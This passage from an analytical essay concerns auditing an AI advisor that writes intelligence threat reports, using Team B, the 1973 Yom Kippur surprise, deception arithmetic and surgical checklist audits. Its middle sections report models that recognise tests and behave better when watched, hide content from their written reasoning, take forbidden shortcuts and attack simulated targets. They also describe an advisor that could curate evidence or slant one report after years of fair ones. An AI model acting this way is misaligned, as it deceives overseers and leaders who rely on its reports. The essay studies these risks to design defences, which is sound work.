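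Many of Team B's specific claims later proved exaggerated. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one secretly. The panel's defenders reply that it was right to challenge the assumption that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

Team B had much of what a good second search requires, including separate staff and access to the secret files, but the choice of members undid much of the benefit. An agency could avoid this by choosing reviewers at random from a qualified pool, or by appointing two teams with opposite known leanings and giving most weight to the evidence both consider strong. AI systems are open to the same problem, since whoever writes the second searcher's instructions can tilt its results.

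### Whether a second model has the same blind spots

A second AI searcher may have learned from much the same text as the advisor, and so may miss the same evidence. Suppose each model misses 20% of the strong exculpatory items. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if 15% of the items are of a kind that neither model recognises, and the remaining misses are independent, both will miss about 15%. The second model then adds little, and agreement between the two makes the search look more complete than it is.

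Having a model from another developer fill in the form should help, though the two models may miss the same evidence because developers draw on similar data. Having a person search a sample of cases is a better safeguard. Planted items also help by showing an auditor what both models miss, at least for the kinds of evidence someone thought to plant.

A foreign state could also exploit a shared weakness by writing material that misleads both models in the same way. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a system built to monitor posts about geopolitical events on X and reports weaknesses in how the system handles adversarial content. The auditor should have a human read evidence from any source that could be trying to deceive.

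### Who controls the case file

A second search can find only what is in the file, so an advisor that also decides what to request from collectors or which documents to store can keep contrary evidence from the searcher. The advisor's past reports can also distort the file, though more slowly. According to the code-review study, code and tests written by an AI agent accumulate until they become the standard by which reviewers judge its next piece of work. Similarly, if last month's threat report enters this month's file, any slant in it looks like independent confirmation.

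Keeping the source documents in a layer that the advisor cannot change can partly address this problem. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software along these lines for reasoning about collections of documents. The software extracts claims, evidence and rebuttals into a fixed record and keeps the working argument separate. The model may propose changes to the argument, but none takes effect until a person accepts it. Only four experts took part in the study, which did not test whether the design prevents slant. A person who approves proposals one by one could still end up with a one-sided argument if the model proposes only changes that favor one side.

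The agency can label the advisor's own reports and exclude them from the evidence. It can also reserve perhaps one in five collection requests for a team that tries to disprove the advisor's leading hypothesis. If that team's requests regularly turn up exculpatory evidence and the advisor's do not, the agency has reason to suspect the advisor's collection methods. Both measures still miss evidence that nobody thought to look for.

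### Whether the advisor recognises a test

Mirrored cases and planted items also depend on the advisor treating a test like real work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings in December 2026 that cast doubt on whether it would. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

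Evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study which found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

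Anthropic's investigators linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about which way the behaviour changed or by how much.

One reply is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates real working conditions, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that models could tell its transcripts from real ones only about as well as by guessing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how recognisable a test is, which an auditor could apply to a set of mirrored cases before relying on them. An intelligence agency is well placed to build realistic tests because it has years of genuine case files to alter. But realism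 has limits. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

Auditors can also give bad results more weight than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which a model under test tried to attack real people outside the test. In repeated simulations, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. An advisor that slants a mirrored case should therefore fail even if it suspected a test, while a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

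Reading the advisor's written reasoning may not reliably reveal whether it is behaving well only for the test. The same AISI research found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

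The most effective way to keep the advisor from recognising an audit is to audit real reports. A second search, blind ratings and a long-run log all work on reports that the advisor has already written for a real reader. If the agency selects reports at random, and only after the advisor has submitted them, nothing in the task can reveal whether a report will be audited. An advisor that behaves well because any report might be audited will therefore behave well in the reports that leaders read. The selection must be random because, if the agency examined only alarming reports, the advisor's developers, and perhaps the advisor, would learn which ones escape scrutiny.

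Random audits can still miss an advisor that reports fairly for years and then slants a single report when an alert would matter most. The log would show no pattern of bias, and an agency that examines one report in ten would have a 90% chance of missing the slanted one. To catch it reliably, someone would have to search the whole file before the leader acts.

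## Missed attacks, delay and false reassurance

Searching a whole case file delays a warning, and listing exculpatory evidence makes the warning less alarming. Both steps help when an advisor exaggerates, but they can lead to deaths if an attack is coming.

### The surprise of October 1973

At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Reservists made up 80% of Israel's army, and its planners counted on at least two days' warning to mobilise them, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. Military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely. Its director, Eli Zeira, announced that war was coming only at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, and he expected it to start four hours later than it did.

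The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, put much of the blame on two premises known as "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Military intelligence therefore read Egypt's build-up as an exercise and Syria's as defensive, although the deployments were larger than any before. On 5 October it still rated the probability of war as "low".

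By then the first premise was out of date. It came largely from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who spied for Israel. According to Brookings, Marwan later told his handlers that President Anwar Sadat had changed his mind and now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for a short advance across the canal. Zeira denied that this information had reached him. In a key assumptions check, analysts ask what would undermine each premise, and a change of mind by Sadat was an obvious answer.

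The Yom Kippur War killed 2,656 Israelis, but it is unclear how many an earlier warning would have saved. One account, summarised in The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), suggests that the first battles in Sinai might have gone no better, and perhaps worse, if Israel had deployed in time.

### What the forms would have shown

An Israeli analyst could have drawn up the matrix below from information available at the time. The ratings are illustrative, and anyone choosing them today knows what happened.

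| | Attack | Egyptian exercise and Syrian defence |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt announces an exercise for 1–7 October | 0 | +2 |
| Egypt calls up reserves, cancels leave and moves ammunition forward | +2 | +1 |
| Syria has 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in May | +2 | 0 |
| Egypt lacks the air power to strike deep into Israel | −2 | 0 |
| King Hussein of Jordan warns that Syria's army is in attack positions | +2 | −1 |
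| Inconsistency score up to 4 October | −2 | −1 |
| Soviet families begin leaving Egypt and Syria on 5 October | +2 | −2 |
| Inconsistency score on 5 October | −2 | −3 |

Until 4 October, this matrix favours the wrong explanation. The Soviet evacuation then reverses the ranking, because Moscow had little reason to fly families out of Egypt during an exercise. The matrix would have been most useful for showing that the entire case against an attack rested on the premise about air power, because without that row the attack ranks first throughout.

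An analyst who believed the premise could still have avoided this conclusion. Senior officials dismissed Hussein's warning as vague and probably guesswork, so they might have rated it 0 in both columns. The two explanations would then have been tied on 5 October. Military intelligence considered the evacuation and still concluded, in a 43-paragraph appraisal, that war was unlikely.

An exculpatory list would probably have made matters worse. It would have included the announced exercise, similar exercises in earlier years, a false alarm in May and Syria's loss of 13 aircraft in an air battle on 13 September, which gave Syria a reason to fear an Israeli attack. Aryeh Shalev, the head of research at military intelligence, presented much of this evidence to Prime Minister Golda Meir on 3 October, and at the end of the meeting she thanked him for calming her down.

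An agency can correct for this by requiring every report to list the evidence against its conclusion. A report that predicts an attack would then need a list of exculpatory evidence, and a report that dismisses one would need a list of the evidence that an attack is coming. In 1973, that list would have shown Meir the Syrian tank numbers and Hussein's warning.

The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) calls the Israeli reading a reasonable interpretation, since Sadat had threatened war several times without acting. American analysts made the same mistake even though they had considered the right hypothesis. In September a CIA source had described a joint Egyptian and Syrian operation in which forces would move "under the guise of training".

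The CIA's introduction to the same documents faults the agency's analysts for not exploring whether leaders might start a war they expected to lose for political gain. But a US estimate in May had said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences. An auditor who checked only whether anyone had raised the possibility would have found it in the May estimate.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as an ordinary working assumption of the kind every government needs. That is fair, but someone still has to notice when an assumption stops holding. In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Gilboa, who once headed the research division that made the 1973 error, recommends choosing the enemy's most likely course of action while continuing to examine the alternatives.

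### Exculpatory evidence supplied by the attacker

Egypt's exercise was a deception, and most participants thought it was real. Israeli interrogators later surveyed about 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers and found only one who had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93% of officers did not know two days before the war.

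If an Israeli spy had asked a randomly chosen Egyptian officer what was going on, an officer who knew of no attack would have said that it was an exercise. The spy would have heard this at least 93% of the time if an attack was coming and perhaps 100% of the time if the exercise was real, so the likelihood ratio in favour of an exercise would have been at most 1.08. The answer would have seemed much stronger evidence than it was because the officer was sincere.

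State B could do the same. Suppose it plans its attacks to look like exercises, holding back the blood until the last moment and giving advance notice. The likelihoods of these two signs before an attack then rise from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.9. The calculation for attack becomes 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0259, and the other two hypotheses keep their values of 0.1458 and 0.0256. The same four facts that gave a 1.2% probability of attack now give 13.1%.

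This is slightly higher than the 12.2% from the armour and the leave on their own. The two reassuring facts no longer count against an attack, but they still count somewhat against a show of force, because State B would usually give no notice in that case.

The leader will rarely know whether State B plans this way. The table shows how the estimate changes with the chance that State B, if it is attacking, has staged both signs.

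| Chance that an attacking State B stages both signs | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 13.1% |

The leader would have to put that chance above about 71% to justify an alert on this evidence. A suspicion of deception is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it seldom justifies an alert by itself.

An analyst also has to assess the two signs together, because one deception plan would produce both. At a 50% chance of staging, averaging each likelihood separately and multiplying the results would give 5.9% instead of 7.6%.

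### What Heuer's advice on deception adds

Heuer suggests adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake each item, and how much reason they would have to do so. He tells analysts who are rechecking the key evidence to ask whether the foreign authorities know about the source. They should also imagine themselves as the other state's deception planner and consider whether that state has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, and what it would gain or lose by doing so.

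An exculpatory list could record the answers beside each item. State B gives up almost nothing by sending its notice. Holding back blood is riskier, because its own wounded soldiers could die if deliveries are delayed. An order sending tank ammunition back to distant depots would be better evidence of peace, because carrying it out would weaken an attack. The best evidence comes from people the deceiver does not control, such as the Soviet officials who evacuated their families in 1973.

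The advisor should judge each item's strength separately from how easily it could be faked. Otherwise an alarmed analyst can mark every reassuring fact as possibly staged and ignore the whole list. The matrix can lead to a similar overreaction. If State B is certain to stage both signs, the attack hypothesis improves from an inconsistency score of −3 to 0 and ranks first, although an exercise is still more than five times as likely.

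### How much time the techniques take

In almost all their interviews for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce heard that many analysts find the techniques too slow, particularly for reports with short deadlines. Advocates replied that using the techniques early saves time later in editing and in agreeing on a text with colleagues. The interviews didn't provide estimates in hours, but the number of cells in a matrix gives a rough idea of the time needed.

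A matrix with 60 items of evidence, as in the USS Iowa experiment, and three hypotheses has 180 cells. At a minute per cell, rating them takes three hours, or seven hours with seven hypotheses, the most Heuer thought manageable. Finding the evidence and rechecking sources takes additional time. Heuer thought the extra work on unlikely hypotheses was worthwhile, but he wrote that experienced analysts might need all eight steps only on highly controversial questions.

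An AI advisor can fill in the cells quickly, so most of the delay would come from people checking its work. A person who spends three minutes on each of 200 documents needs ten hours to search the file. Ten people could finish in an hour, but none of them would have read the whole file, so they might miss connections between documents.

Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, gives rapid tempo and deliberate deception as two of the reasons to use structured techniques, since both expose the limits of intuition. Edmondson warns in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital systems that reward speed can gradually weaken analysts' understanding without causing any immediate error. Both concerns suggest that agencies should do as much of the slow work as possible before a crisis.

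| Time before a decision | Typical question | Audits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Is State B preparing for war? | Key assumptions check, locked hypotheses, full second search, independent ratings |
| Hours | Why did State B move its armour last night? | Prewritten questions, a second search by another AI system, human checks of the strongest items |
| Minutes | Are these missiles real? | Tests completed beforehand, a separate sensor, a log for later review |

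A leader can act without waiting for an audit. In late September 1973 Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, thought war unlikely but still ordered reinforcements to the Golan. The reinforcements doubled the number of tanks there and, in Brookings' judgment, saved the front.

Suppose State B's neighbour can take a similar precaution that does a tenth as much harm as a needless alert and prevents half the damage of a surprise attack. If a missed attack is again nine times as bad as a needless alert, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of attack is above about 2.2%. The neighbour's leader could take it even at a 10% chance that an attacking State B staged the signs, and keep the full alert for later.

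### When only minutes remain

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Nobody can complete a useful matrix in that time, and a language model that produced one instantly would give the leader more to read without adding evidence.

A second sensor that works differently from the first can make it much easier to confirm or dismiss an alarm. Suppose that at a given moment the chance of a real missile attack is 1 in 100,000. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 moments without an attack. If it raises the alarm, the probability of a real attack is only about 1%. If an equally reliable radar also raises the alarm, the probability rises to about 91%. If the radar should see the missiles by then and does not, the probability falls to about 0.01%. These figures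 are invented and assume that no single fault can trigger both alarms.

The empty radar screen is exculpatory evidence that a leader can use in minutes. An AI advisor in such a system should therefore pass on both readings directly and clearly report if one sensor is not working. Auditors would have to test beforehand whether it does this reliably, because they could not correct its summary in time.

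### Completed checklists as reassurance

Hospitals have tested what happens when a successful checklist becomes routine. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared results at eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item list. Ontario later made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared over 100,000 operations before adoption with a similar number afterwards.

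| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The improvements at the eight hospitals were large, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The Ontario differences could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't show that the checklist was useless. Most of the Ontario operations were also outpatient procedures, which left less room for improvement.

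Urbach suggested that a compulsory checklist may fail in hospitals that don't believe in it, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. His team's data offer little support for this. The team expected hospitals that adopted the checklist early to be more enthusiastic, but the checklist had about the same effect in early and late adopters. However, adoption date is only a crude measure of enthusiasm.

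Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Such figures can be very unreliable. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading* describes one hospital where the patient notes showed 100% compliance, while observers in the operating theatre found 3.5%. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), based on observing operations in the UK, where the checklist is compulsory, also suggests that practice falls short of the high rates in hospital audits.

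A form that staff complete whether or not they have done the checks has no diagnosticity, and neither does an exculpatory list that an AI advisor always fills in. The hospital studies measured how far the paperwork differed from what staff did, but not how much it raised anyone's trust. They therefore show that false reassurance is possible, but not how common it is.

In 1973, Israeli leaders Meir and Dayan were sure that secret listening devices in Egypt would alert them to an attack, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). They did not know that the devices were off. Only Zeira could authorise their use, and he was reluctant to risk exposing them. The lack of an alert was therefore no evidence that Israel was safe. An audit form that records "no warning received" should also record whether the source was working.

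The Agranat Commission found that the army relied so completely on the promise of early warning that it never prepared a detailed plan for its regular forces to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts. A leader whose agency certifies its AI advisor's reports could likewise be tempted to neglect precautions that would still work if the advisor were wrong.

Adding another reviewer can also give false comfort. After the war, the commission recommended that Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, build up its own analysis so that military intelligence would no longer be the only source. Israel had two analytic services by the time of the 1982 war in Lebanon, but they did not provide a check because Mossad became too close to its local Christian allies and the head of military intelligence avoided challenging it.

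### Whether required doubt dulls warning

Critics of compulsory exculpatory lists can argue that a reluctant leader can use them as an excuse to wait. Suppose the leader halves the odds of attack whenever a report includes such a list, whatever the list contains. A sound estimate of 15% then falls to 8.1%, and the leader does not order an alert. Defenders of the techniques also cannot point to a record of better warnings. Artner and colleagues listed whether structured techniques improve warning among the questions that nobody had answered.

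But false alarms also weaken later warnings. In April 1973 Marwan reported that war would begin in mid-May. Military intelligence disagreed, Israel called up some reservists anyway, and no attack came. When Shalev reassured Meir in October, he reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May. An audit that stops poorly supported alarms could therefore make leaders more likely to believe a well-supported one.

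The case for requiring doubt is even stronger when the response might involve nuclear weapons. A leader who launches them after a false alarm starts the war the warning was meant to prevent. If a false alarm would do as much harm as a miss, the leader should act only when the probability of attack is above 50%. Even the 13.1% estimate for a deceptive State B is far below that.

Missing a conventional attack can also create nuclear danger. Brookings reports that on 7 October 1973, Dayan, shaken by the surprise attack, put Israel's nuclear deterrent on alert. The CIA's released documents do not settle whether Israel readied nuclear weapons or only appeared to. Either way, a government that misses an attack may have to make its most dangerous decisions while its forces are losing ground.

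The right amount of delay therefore depends on what the leader is about to do. An agency could send an urgent warning immediately, mark it as unaudited, and let the leader take minor precautions that are easy to reverse. It could require a full second search before any step that State B might mistake for preparation for an attack. The leader may fix on the first estimate and give the audited one too little weight, so the agency should also state in the first message which checks are missing and when the results will arrive.
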